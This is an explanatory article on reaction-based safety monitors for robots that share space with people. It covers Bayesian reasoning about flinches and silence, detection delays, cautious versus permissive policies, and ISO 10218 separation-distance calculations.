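# Detecting Unsafe Robot Behaviour from Human Reactions in Shared Spaces

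## What counts as unsafe when a robot shares space with people

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with people and robots working close enough to touch, whether or not anyone intends contact. It includes factory arms that pass parts to workers, powered exoskeletons that move a patient's legs, and the mobile robots and humanoids now entering homes and public places. Engineers can fit these robots with a monitor, a system that tracks the robot in operation and gives a warning, slows the robot or stops it when it classifies the behaviour as unsafe. A scene monitor uses only the robot's own state and the positions or images of people and objects. A reaction-based monitor also uses people's reactions, such as their facial expressions, words, gaze, heart rate, brain signals, flinches or pushes. A reaction here means any response to the robot, deliberate or not,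 that an observer or instrument can detect.

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench hands metal brackets to a seated worker. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides a handover into an approach and a physical exchange, which starts when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has fully let go. On the twelfth bracket, the worker reaches out, stops and pulls back. The gripper may have been heading for her knuckles, or the arm may have brought the wrong bracket. She may have been reading a drawing and not heard the arm coming. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) lists both evasive trunk movements and frozen postures among the cues of startle and surprise when a robot approaches a busy person. She may also just be careful. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), some participants held the object without really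 pulling, and a few asked the robot aloud to let go, until a timer opened the gripper ten seconds after the robot had asked them to take it. Or she may have been about to sneeze. Her movement could look much the same to the arm's software in all five cases, but the arm needs to stop at once only if the gripper was heading for her knuckles.

### Where people and robots meet

Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024), in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, sort these encounters by type of contact. Contact can be direct, as when a therapist's robot moves a patient's arm, or through an object, as in a handover or when a person and a robot carry a load together. The two can also work side by side without needing to touch. They may still collide, because careful planning cannot rule out a collision when people move in ways the planner did not foresee (Zanella, Califano and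 Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

The typical robot that shares space with people in factories is the collaborative robot, or cobot, a light arm with rounded edges that works outside a cage. Zanella and colleagues warn that people too easily assume such an arm is safe by design and neglect other controls. Accordingly, the 2025 revision of the main industrial safety standard now uses "collaborative" to describe a whole application rather than a robot.

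Rehabilitation devices, by contrast, stay in contact with the user throughout the session. The Atalante exoskeleton weighs 80 kg and drives the hips, knees and ankles of a person who may have no control over their legs. Mobile robots mostly pass people at a distance, though *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* also describes users who guide a robot's arm or adjust its position by hand. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026), and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are now developing robots for homes too. Research on humanoids has concentrated on physical safety, according to a review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), while the key safety standards have lagged behind the technology.

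### Unsafe behaviour, error, perceived danger and surprise

Discussions of robot safety often run together four things that can each occur alone.

Unsafe behaviour is robot behaviour that creates a real chance of injuring someone, whether or not anyone notices. Pagliarani and colleagues use the usual engineering terms, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of that harm with its probability. Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should also mean freedom from pain and discomfort. Limiting the definition to injury keeps discomfort separate, as something people feel.

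*Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides a clear example. In this clinical trial, forty people with paraplegia walked in two powered exoskeletons and a conventional brace. One participant, who had no feeling in his legs, suffered a compression fracture of the heel bone. Late in the afternoon he noticed that his left calf was warmer than his right, and that evening, while washing, he saw that the ankle was blue and swollen. Chen and colleagues could not establish when the bone broke or which device was responsible. They describe no malfunction, and instead point to the participant's four years without weight-bearing training and their own failure to build up the load gradually. As far as anyone can tell, the equipment worked as designed, and the patient was neither frightened nor startled.

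Robot error is behaviour that departs from what people intended or expected, and it may be harmless. A robot vacuum that gets stuck under the same sofa every week commits an error each time, even once its owner expects it, but it endangers nobody. It is not always clear whose intention counts. In June 2026 Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reported that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, called the kick accidental, part of a martial-arts show in China, and wrote that the episode ended well. On the engineers' account, this was unsafe behaviour without robot error. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, define errors as "actions not as intended" but leave the final judgement to the people with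 a stake in the interaction. The child's parents would presumably have called the kick an error, but the chance of injury was the same whether or not it was one.

In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) define perceived danger as the expectation of harm from an encounter, real or imagined. They argue that it is not simply the reverse of perceived safety, which is how safe a person feels near a robot. People seldom think about feeling safe until they stop feeling so, whereas a sense of danger is active and hard to ignore. Their questionnaire therefore covers alertness and physical vulnerability as well as fear. One of their examples is a care robot that moves a knife too quickly while cutting up an older person's food. In that case, the person may well be both afraid and in real danger. Fear and real danger did not coincide for a 41-year-old patient in *Retrospective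 safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026). He gave up after two sessions because the device made him apprehensive, although he had no injury. Across 33 patients and 546 sessions, the only adverse effect attributed to the device was another patient's low blood pressure, with fatigue and dizziness.

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, put the gap between physical and perceived safety into a formula. Their index starts from the distance between person and robot, subtracts the robot's stopping distance and a minimum clearance, and divides by the width of the zone between "too close" and "comfortably far". The result, held between 0 and 1, is then raised to a power ρ that varies from person to person:

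safety index = [(distance − stopping distance − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)]^ρ

With the example limits of 0.46 m and 3.7 m, a robot standing still 2.08 m away scores 0.5 when ρ is 1. At the same distance, the score drops to 0.25 for a wary person (ρ = 2) and rises to about 0.71 for a relaxed one (ρ = 0.5).

Surprise is the response to a violated expectation. Kirschner and colleagues had 29 people work through a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby and then approached them, the first time without warning. In one set of trials, the arm approached at 0.25 m/s, a speed that safety practice already accepts for hand-guided programming. A participant who looks up with raised eyebrows, sees that the arm has stopped short and goes back to the quiz has only been surprised. But surprise can also create danger, because a strong enough startle produces a fast, involuntary movement that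 may carry a hand into the path of an arm that would otherwise have missed it.

Staging a harmless robot error in front of volunteers is much easier than exposing them to a real hazard, and most studies of reactions have measured responses to errors. A monitor that recognises the face people make when a robot drops a cup may still fail to recognise danger.

### Why safety is hard here

The traditional way to protect people from robots is to keep the two apart, which doesn't work when the task requires touch. Zanella and colleagues note that one could trivially satisfy the safety standards by leaving the robot switched off. A robot that only ever avoids contact has a milder form of the same problem. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that it may halt or withdraw so often that no useful collaboration is left. Allowing contact means limiting its force, and even a robot that looks soft can do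 damage through speed, heavy moving parts, a narrow point of contact or energy stored in its springs. The tolerable load also depends on the person, so no general figure covers a robot working near the head of a premature infant.

Whether a robot is safe also depends on the people around it. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if someone ran into it while it stood still. It could presumably do nothing, so they treat safety as a property of the whole situation, including the task, the surroundings and what the person does. A monitor that accounts for this must predict human movement using sensors that people constantly block. For example, when a worker leans across a bench, her back can hide her hand from the camera. Pagliarani and colleagues list lost observability, wrong predictions of human motion and delayed feedback among the ways active safety systems fail.

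Learned controllers add a further difficulty because, unlike the program of a conventional arm, they produce motions that nobody listed in advance, and they may meet conditions unlike those in their training. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, find that detailed recordings of contact failures and near misses are scarce, so controllers have few examples from which to learn caution. They also report that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movement, still misjudge limits on force, region and tolerance in complicated contact. Mathematical guarantees are of limited help because the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from free movement to impact, or from sticking to sliding, and a proof of safety for one condition often fails to carry over to the next. Position limits are not enough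 either, since a command to move to a point just behind a stiff surface produces a large force at the surface.

### What a reaction can add

The worker at the bench may know that the bracket is still hot from welding, or that her wrist is healing from a sprain. The arm's sensors detect neither fact, and its software has no rule for them, but her pulling away crudely reflects what she knows. Bremers and colleagues adopt the phrase "humans as sensors" for this idea, and classify errors by whether the one who commits them recognises them and whether other people do. Reactions are most valuable when people nearby notice a problem that the robot's software misses. Similar cases are fairly common among humans. In a diary study by Sellen that Bremers and colleagues cite, 15.6 per cent of 527 classifiable everyday errors were discovered only because somebody else noticed them. There is no reason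 to expect the same figure for robots, but it suggests that observers can catch errors that would otherwise be missed.

People must notice a problem before they can react to it, and the man with the broken heel could not. Another participant in the same trial developed a pressure sore from stiff new shoes, where a person with normal sensation would have felt pain and complained. Someone with their back turned has a similar limitation until they turn around. Even people who notice a problem may not respond visibly. Bremers and colleagues report earlier findings that people talk more when a robot breaks a social norm than when it fails technically, and that they smile, nod and shake their heads less when no one else is present. This is a problem for safety because a monitor ought to protect a person who is alone with a technically faulty arm.

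The path from a hazard to a change in the robot's behaviour therefore has several links:

1. An event occurs: the arm swings the bracket towards the worker's hand.
2. She perceives it and takes it for something wrong.
3. She reacts, by pulling back, frowning or speaking.
4. A camera, microphone, force sensor or electrode records the reaction.
5. Software classifies the recording as a sign of trouble or as ordinary work.
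6. The robot slows, stops, retreats or asks what is the matter.

Losses compound at each step from hazard to detection. Suppose people notice 80 per cent of hazards and react visibly to 70 per cent of those, the sensors capture 90 per cent of the reactions, and the software recognises 80 per cent of what it receives. The monitor then catches about 40 per cent of hazards (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but they show why a good classification score on clean recordings of people who all saw the robot fail is weak evidence of how well the monitor protects people at the bench.

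Detection delay is the time from the start of the error or hazard to the monitor's decision, and the robot still needs time to brake afterwards. During a one-second delay, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm, and one moving at 1 m/s, the highest speed in Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, travels a metre. A person's reaction to a single fast blow may come too late to help, so reaction-based monitors seem better suited to hazards that build up slowly or recur.

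### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor judges 100 short stretches of video, 20 of which contain a robot error:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No robot error | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the monitor catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. A false alarm is a warning or stop when nothing was wrong. The monitor gives 8 false alarms in 80 uneventful stretches, a rate of 10 per cent.

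Many studies condense such a table into one number, the macro-F1. The F1 score for each class is twice the number of correct decisions for that class, divided by that doubled number plus all missed errors and false alarms. This gives 30 / (30 + 5 + 8), or 0.70, for errors and 144 / (144 + 5 + 8), or 0.92, for uneventful stretches. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.81. Weighting the classes equally keeps the more common one from dominating the score. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 80 per cent of the time on these data, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

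The score does not measure delay, and it counts a missed crushing hazard the same as a missed dropped cup. It also depends on whether the rows of the table record errors or hazards. Suppose that only 4 of the 20 errors put anyone at risk, and that the monitor caught 2 of those. The same monitor then has a sensitivity of 50 per cent as a detector of unsafe behaviour. Its other 13 alarms on errors become false alarms, which makes 21 false alarms in 96 safe stretches, or 22 per cent. Even 4 hazards in 100 stretches is a far higher base rate (how often the event occurs) than any workplace would tolerate, and the rarer the hazard, the smaller the share of alarms that point to a real one.

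## How a human reaction becomes evidence that a robot is unsafe

When a worker jerks her hand away from a robot arm, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people jerk away from unsafe behaviour than from safe behaviour, and on how common unsafe behaviour was to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

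odds of danger after the reaction = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reaction when the robot is unsafe, divided by its probability when the robot is safe.

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) applied the rule to road traffic. A self-driving car cannot see a pedestrian hidden by the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle's driver can, and may brake. Five people drove through 1,440 encounters in a simulator, half of them with a pedestrian. The researchers grouped the driving into ten typical patterns of speed and acceleration, then counted how often each pattern occurred when a given spot on the road was occupied and when it was empty. Those counts supplied the likelihoods, and the resulting maps of the hidden area were better than those from standard methods. A monitor at a workbench needs similar counts for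 flinches and frowns, including how often they occur when nothing is wrong.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor divides the working day into short windows, and the robot behaves unsafely in one window in 1,000. The monitor gives an alarm in 90 per cent of the unsafe windows and 5 per cent of the safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. An alarm therefore raises the odds that a window is unsafe from 1:999 to 18:999, which is a probability of 18 / 1,017, or about 1.8 per cent.

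Counting windows gives the same answer. Of 10,000 windows, 10 are unsafe and produce 9 alarms, while 9,990 are safe and produce about 500. If each window lasts two seconds, that is about one false alarm every 40 seconds over five and a half hours.

A minor precaution can be worth taking even when 98 of every 100 alarms are false. If slowing down would prevent the injury, the robot is right to slow after every alarm as long as an injury is more than about 55 times as bad as a needless slowdown (999 / 18). A broken finger is surely more than 55 times as bad as a lost second. Halting the production line until a supervisor arrives is harder to justify.

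A second, independent cue of equal strength multiplies the odds by 18 again, raising them to 324 to 999, a probability of about 24 per cent. A third would raise the probability to 85 per cent. By this arithmetic, a designer could build a good monitor from several mediocre cues, provided they are independent.

### Cues with a common cause

Two cues are independent here if, once we know whether the robot is unsafe, one doesn't help predict the other. Cues from a single startled person are not independent in this sense. Bremers and colleagues cite work by Stiber and Huang in which people reacted to a robot's error in more ways as the error unfolded, for example by raising their eyebrows and then speaking. A camera and a microphone may therefore record the same startle, and if a colleague caused it by dropping a tray, both cues wrongly suggest that the robot is unsafe.

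Suppose the microphone also gives an alarm after 50 per cent of the camera's false alarms, rather than 5 per cent, and after 95 per cent of its correct ones. The second cue's likelihood ratio is then only 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, and the probability of danger after both cues is about 3 per cent instead of 24 per cent.

Reactions from several people in a group may not be independent evidence, because people watch each other. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session with dancers in which someone mistakenly played a recording from one robot on another robot in different surroundings. For about ten seconds, the people present exchanged glances, shifted and made worried noises without speaking, and then someone pressed the red stop button. If one person's reaction prompted the next, all of them together may have been only slightly stronger evidence than one. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found little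 earlier work on how groups react to errors by non-social robots outside the laboratory, so it is hard to say how much the additional reactions add.

Repeated judgements by one person, even a calm one, are not fully independent evidence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers judge the moves of a Pac-Man player as correct or bad. Their learning algorithm treated each judgement as having a 70 per cent chance of being right, so every approval multiplied the odds that a move was good by 0.7 / 0.3. Two approvals raised the probability that a move was good from 50 per cent to 84 per cent. In a footnote they concede that a teacher who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, which makes the second approval weaker evidence than the first.

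Another complication is that the robot influences the reactions it observes. Afolabi and colleagues assumed that the driver in front was not responding to the car behind, which is reasonable on a road. But a worker at a bench is responding to the robot that observes her, and its next movement affects her next reaction. If a robot arm brakes whenever she flinches, she might become calmer or jumpier.

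A reaction does not identify its own cause. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) points out that the same driving behaviour can fit several states of the hidden road, and that earlier models often ignored this. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) found that people frowned and averted their gaze after incorrect robot behaviour, but also that they differed markedly in expressiveness and that some reactions did not match the event. A reaction with a likelihood ratio of 18 for an expressive worker might therefore have a ratio of 3 for a reserved colleague on the next shift.

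### How far the robot travels in the meantime

Evidence also has to arrive in time. The distance a robot covers before its monitor reaches a decision is simple to calculate:

distance travelled = speed × delay

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to begin responding to something they see. In that time, a robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers about 6 cm. If the software then takes another quarter of a second, the arm will have moved about 12 cm in total. In eight seconds, it would move 2 m.

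In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) found that a working system took an average of 7.70 seconds to detect a robot's error from people's faces and speech while they assembled a bench. Including errors that people reported aloud, the average was 8.98 seconds. In a packing task, the system took 4.78 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 0.25 m/s to travel 1.2 m. Some of the delay was a design choice. The facial detector needed signs of a reaction in more than half of a four-second window, so a person had to react for roughly two seconds before it could respond. An arm at that speed would travel half a metre in that time.

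These errors included a missed pipe and a jar of nuts in the wrong box, which gave people little reason to react quickly. Bremers and colleagues report that people respond faster to more severe errors, so a hazard might well shorten the delay, but it would have to be much shorter to prevent a collision. If a gripper is 10 cm from a hand and moving towards it at 0.25 m/s, the person must react, the software must detect the reaction and the brakes must stop the robot, all within 0.4 seconds.

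Waiting for a second cue makes the alarm more credible, but the arm moves another 12 cm every half-second. The robot can instead slow down at the first cue and stop at the second. If the first cue cuts the arm's speed to 0.05 m/s, the arm moves 40 cm during a further eight-second wait instead of 2 m.

A person's reaction can prevent harm from a grip that tightens over several seconds. It can also prevent harm from an arm that passes too close to someone's head on every cycle, if the person ducks on the first pass and the robot changes its path before the third. After a single fast blow, the reaction is only evidence of the injury, but that evidence is still useful if it helps prevent a second blow or helps the operator identify which movement to correct.

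### Has the person noticed the robot?

A person's reaction can be evidence about the robot, and also about whether the person has noticed a danger that the robot has already calculated. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2024) built a model on this second idea in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, using a self-driving car and a pedestrian as the example. Their 2021 preprint defines danger as a situation in which the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold if neither party changes course. This definition is narrower than unsafe behaviour in general, but it lets the car compute danger from positions and speeds.

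The model assumes that a pedestrian chooses whichever action has the lowest total cost:

total cost = goal cost + β × safety cost

This leaves out two weights, which both equal 1 in the simulations. The goal cost increases with the distance left to walk and with effort, and the safety cost increases as the car gets closer. The danger awareness coefficient, β, is 1 for a "concerned" pedestrian, who takes the car into account, and 0 for an "unconcerned" one, who walks as if the car were not there. Unconcerned pedestrians may not have seen the car, or may assume that avoiding a collision is the car's job. Children who do not recognise the danger also count as unconcerned.

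Hosseinzadeh and colleagues justify using only two values for human caution with level-k game theory, which ranks people by how many steps of reasoning they use to predict what others will do. A level-0 pedestrian ignores the car and walks on. A level-1 pedestrian expects the car to ignore them, so they keep clear. A level-2 pedestrian expects the car to keep clear, so they walk on, as at level 0. A level-3 pedestrian keeps clear again, and higher levels continue to alternate between these two behaviours.

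The argument works because the model lets each pedestrian choose between just two policies. A real pedestrian can partly trust a car and edge forward while watching it. The coefficient also reveals little about what someone is thinking, since β is 0 both for a person who has not seen the car and for a person who is sure it will stop.

The car starts with a 50 per cent probability that the pedestrian is concerned and updates it by Bayes' rule after each movement. At any moment the pedestrian can run or walk in either direction or stand still. In the published simulations, the car models the pedestrian as taking the best of these five actions half the time and otherwise choosing among all five at random. If stepping back is best for a concerned pedestrian and walking on is best for an unconcerned one, the probability of a step back is about 0.6 for the first (0.5 plus a fifth of 0.5) and 0.1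 for the second. The likelihood ratio is 6, so one step back raises the probability of concern to 86 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed randomness. The preprint put the random share at a tenth instead of a half, which makes the likelihood ratio 46, so a single step back would raise the probability that the car is unsafe to 98 per cent. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues assumed both values without measuring any pedestrians.

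When the car is far away, concerned and unconcerned pedestrians both keep walking, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the car cannot tell them apart by watching. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore have the car provoke a response by switching on a danger signal, such as its high beams, when the risk of collision begins to constrain its plan. They compare this to a driver who sounds the horn and then watches what the pedestrian does. A pedestrian who had not noticed the car can now step back. If the pedestrian keeps walking, the car has good reason to stop.

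They tested the scheme on 1,000 simulated pedestrians, half of them concerned, a quarter unconcerned, and a quarter unaware until they received the signal. Signalling cut the number of slowdowns by about 90 per cent and the number of full stops by about 70 per cent. Compared with an earlier planner by Fisac and colleagues, the scheme roughly halved slowdowns and cut full stops by about 70 per cent. These are large gains in efficiency, but the pedestrians obeyed the same cost formula that the car used to interpret them, and the simulation made the unaware ones notice the signal. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but do not establish whether they do.

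The simulations also showed that the car could not learn accurately whether a concerned pedestrian was aware if the pedestrian misjudged the car's position. Such a pedestrian reacted late or, if the misjudgement was larger, ran forward across the street instead of back to the pavement.

In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) tested the idea on a real mobile robot, the LoCoBot WidowX-250, which met a walking person head-on and tracked their legs with a laser scanner. The robot distinguished concerned people from unconcerned ones and kept farther away from the unconcerned, which increased its deviation from the shortest path by 62 per cent. This is better evidence than a simulation, although it comes from a staged encounter at a walking pace or less. The system updated twice per second, so even with a top speed of only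 0.3 m/s along each axis, the robot could travel 15 cm along each axis between decisions.

### When nobody reacts

If reactions are evidence of danger, their absence can be evidence of safety. For the monitor in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so a quiet window lowers the probability of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

In *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), an expert watched a robot car drive and took over when it was about to go wrong. The algorithm treated all the driving the expert let pass as "good enough", except for the last stretch before each takeover. The car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. But the method assumes that the expert watches throughout and takes over as soon as the driving is no longer good enough, and a worker with her own job to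 do is much less likely to do that.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows what is at stake. In this theoretical model, published in 2016, a robot that is unsure what a person wants can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give the person the chance to switch it off. Waiting is the best choice if the person is reasonably rational. Suppose an action is worth +1 nine times in ten and −20 the tenth time. Acting at once has an expected value of −1.1 and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting is worth +0.9 if the person catches every bad case. If they miss half of the bad cases, it is worth −0.1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. (The numbers are invented.)

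A lack of reaction can be weak evidence of safety, because people can miss or ignore danger. Someone with their back to the robot reacts no more often in danger than in safety, so their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information. Distraction has a similar effect on someone facing the robot. In the previous section's invented chain from hazard to detection, only 40 per cent of hazards led to an alarm. Silence from that monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63, and lowers the probability of danger only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600.

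Trust is a harder problem, because a person who trusts the robot may see everything and still do nothing. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from human takeovers, models a person as intervening when their preferred action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. An observer who expects the robot to slow down will not intervene, and the jar may break. A long record of good behaviour presumably strengthens that expectation, so a lack of reaction may become less informative just as the robot's operators become more inclined to rely on it.

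Habituation is also a problem for the monitor. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants directed an assistant called Laundrobot, which kept putting clothes in the wrong baskets. They usually reacted more strongly to the first error than to the last. If people also get used to dangerous errors, such as an arm that swings too close, the monitor will detect weaker reactions even though the danger is the same.

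Many people also notice a robot and carry on. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes how passers-by reacted to a robot that was showing uncertainty in a city street. Most of those who noticed it stared, turned their heads to keep it in view and walked on without slowing down. They may have been curious, busy or content to let someone else deal with it.

Even people who have been asked to give feedback disagree about what silence means. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that trainers follow different strategies and some use a lack of feedback to show whether an action was right or wrong. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers, whose only task was to judge the moves, were silent about 30 per cent of the time. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that, as a consequence, robot learning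 methods that rely only on avoiding interventions do well when interventions are highly informative and get worse as the signal weakens.

The likelihood ratio of silence depends on where the person is looking, what they expect and how often they have seen the same thing. Unless a monitor can estimate these, it is safer to set the ratio to 1, which leaves the probability of danger unchanged.

### Adding caution or relaxing limits

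A designer must then decide how reactions may change the robot's behaviour. Under a cautious policy, a reaction may slow the robot, stop it or make it keep its distance, but can never permit anything the robot's other safety limits forbid. A more permissive policy also lets the robot move faster or come closer when people seem calm or aware of it.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' car follows the permissive policy, driving on without stopping once it judges that a pedestrian has seen it and stepped back. The researchers argue that giving the robot sole responsibility for safety wastes people's willingness to cooperate, and in the preprint they hope that such methods will keep people from taking advantage of cautious machines. This method may not, because the car stops for a pedestrian who ignores it and drives past one who gives way, so a bold pedestrian still goes first.

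The two policies differ most when the software is wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps back because she has dropped her keys. Under the permissive policy, the software may treat this as a sign that she has seen the car, and the car may drive on towards her. A second step back would raise the estimated probability that she is aware of the car to 97 per cent, even though it has the same cause as the first and adds almost no evidence. Under the cautious policy, the same mistake does not affect how the car drives, because signs of awareness never loosen its limits. If the monitor misses a flinch, the robot is as safe as it would have been without the monitor, and a false alarm delays the robot.

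After detecting a possible error, Stiber and colleagues' robot asks the user how the task is going. If the user says all is well, the facial detector temporarily becomes less sensitive. This is sensible when the error is a misplaced jar. With a real hazard, however, the user may say all is well before she has seen the problem, and the robot would then need a stronger reaction to detect her alarm.

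Caution also has drawbacks. A robot that slowed down every 40 seconds for no reason would tempt its operators to disconnect the monitor. Stopping can also be unsafe, since an arm that has pinned a hand against the bench must back off. In the encounter Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested, a robot that treated everyone as unaware would have made the 62 per cent larger detour every time, which roughly indicates how much efficiency such caution loses.

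The cautious policy would keep much of the danger awareness model. The robot could still keep farther from people who seem not to have noticed it and signal to them, though a sudden horn within arm's reach might startle someone into putting a hand in the way. It could also lift the precautions that reactions had triggered. If the worker flinches and then returns to her drawing, and the scene monitor shows that the space is clear, the arm can resume its ordinary speed, but it should go no faster and no closer than if she had never flinched.

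## Distance limits, force limits and monitors that watch the scene

The arm at the workbench has to obey a set of limits regardless of how people react to it. Most of these limits come from ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. A reaction-based monitor is only worth adding if it catches hazards that both these limits and newer scene monitors miss.

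### What the 2025 standard covers

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install a robot in a working cell. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics. ISO filled this gap in 2016 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into Part 2. The method for calculating a safe distance is now in a normative annex, which binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, while the limits on contact force are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. ISO (2025) still lists the specification as a complement to the new standard, and researchers still cite it by number.

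ISO/TS 15066 described four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, all of which remain in the 2025 standard. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly. In a monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters the shared space, and a safety function, which the 2025 standard calls monitored standstill, checks that it stays still until they leave. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving as long as it could stop before reaching anyone. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or squeeze. A monitored stop suits a worker who loads parts into a stationary machine, but it doesn't work if the robot has to bring her parts, because the arm can't move while she is nearby.

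The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and ISO assumes that the people inside are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 excludes medical robots, service robots for the public and consumer products. It therefore does not cover exoskeletons, robot vacuum cleaners or home humanoids. Within the factory, Part 1 now covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would presumably include a worker reaching across a moving arm to save time.

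### Far enough away to stop

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one quantity, the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot must slow down or stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 0.5 m/s. The control system needs 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s.

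| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Margins of 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
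| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Included in the 0.2 m | |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | | about 0.97 m |

The worker's walking makes up two thirds of the total distance, and the arm's movement adds only 12.5 cm. Halving the arm's speed would cut just 6 cm if the arm still took 0.3 s to stop. If the slower arm also stopped in half the time, the distance would fall to 0.64 m, mostly because the worker would have less time to walk.

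The required separation distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a maximum of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. The arm moved at up to 0.3 m/s, took 0.08 s to react and 0.15 s to stop, and had margins totalling 0.12 m. These values give a required separation of about 0.35 m if the arm brakes evenly. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 0.53 m.

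A robot can also solve the formula for its own speed, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). If S is the current distance, a the arm's braking deceleration, T_r the reaction time, v_h the person's speed and C all the margins together, the fastest the arm may approach is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

The arm in the example brakes at about 1.67 m/s². It is allowed to approach at 0.5 m/s when the worker is 0.97 m away, but at only 0.21 m/s when she is 0.6 m away. At 0.36 m or less it is not allowed to approach at all, so with these figures speed and separation monitoring rules out a handover.

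Working cells often use a simpler version. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers, a horizontal laser scanner watches two fields around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the outer warning field is empty, slows proportionally as a person crosses it, and stops when they reach the inner protective field. The scanner covers only one horizontal plane, so the margins must allow for a person's arm reaching over that plane. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that the object in the field may also be another robot or an automated vehicle. If the scanner cannot tell these from people, the robot has to slow for all of them.

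A distance that was safe at installation may not stay safe. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing uncertainty grows by 10 cm. The required distance rises from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A 2 m gap, which used to be enough, is now 0.86 m too small, but a monitor still using the old settings would raise no alarm.

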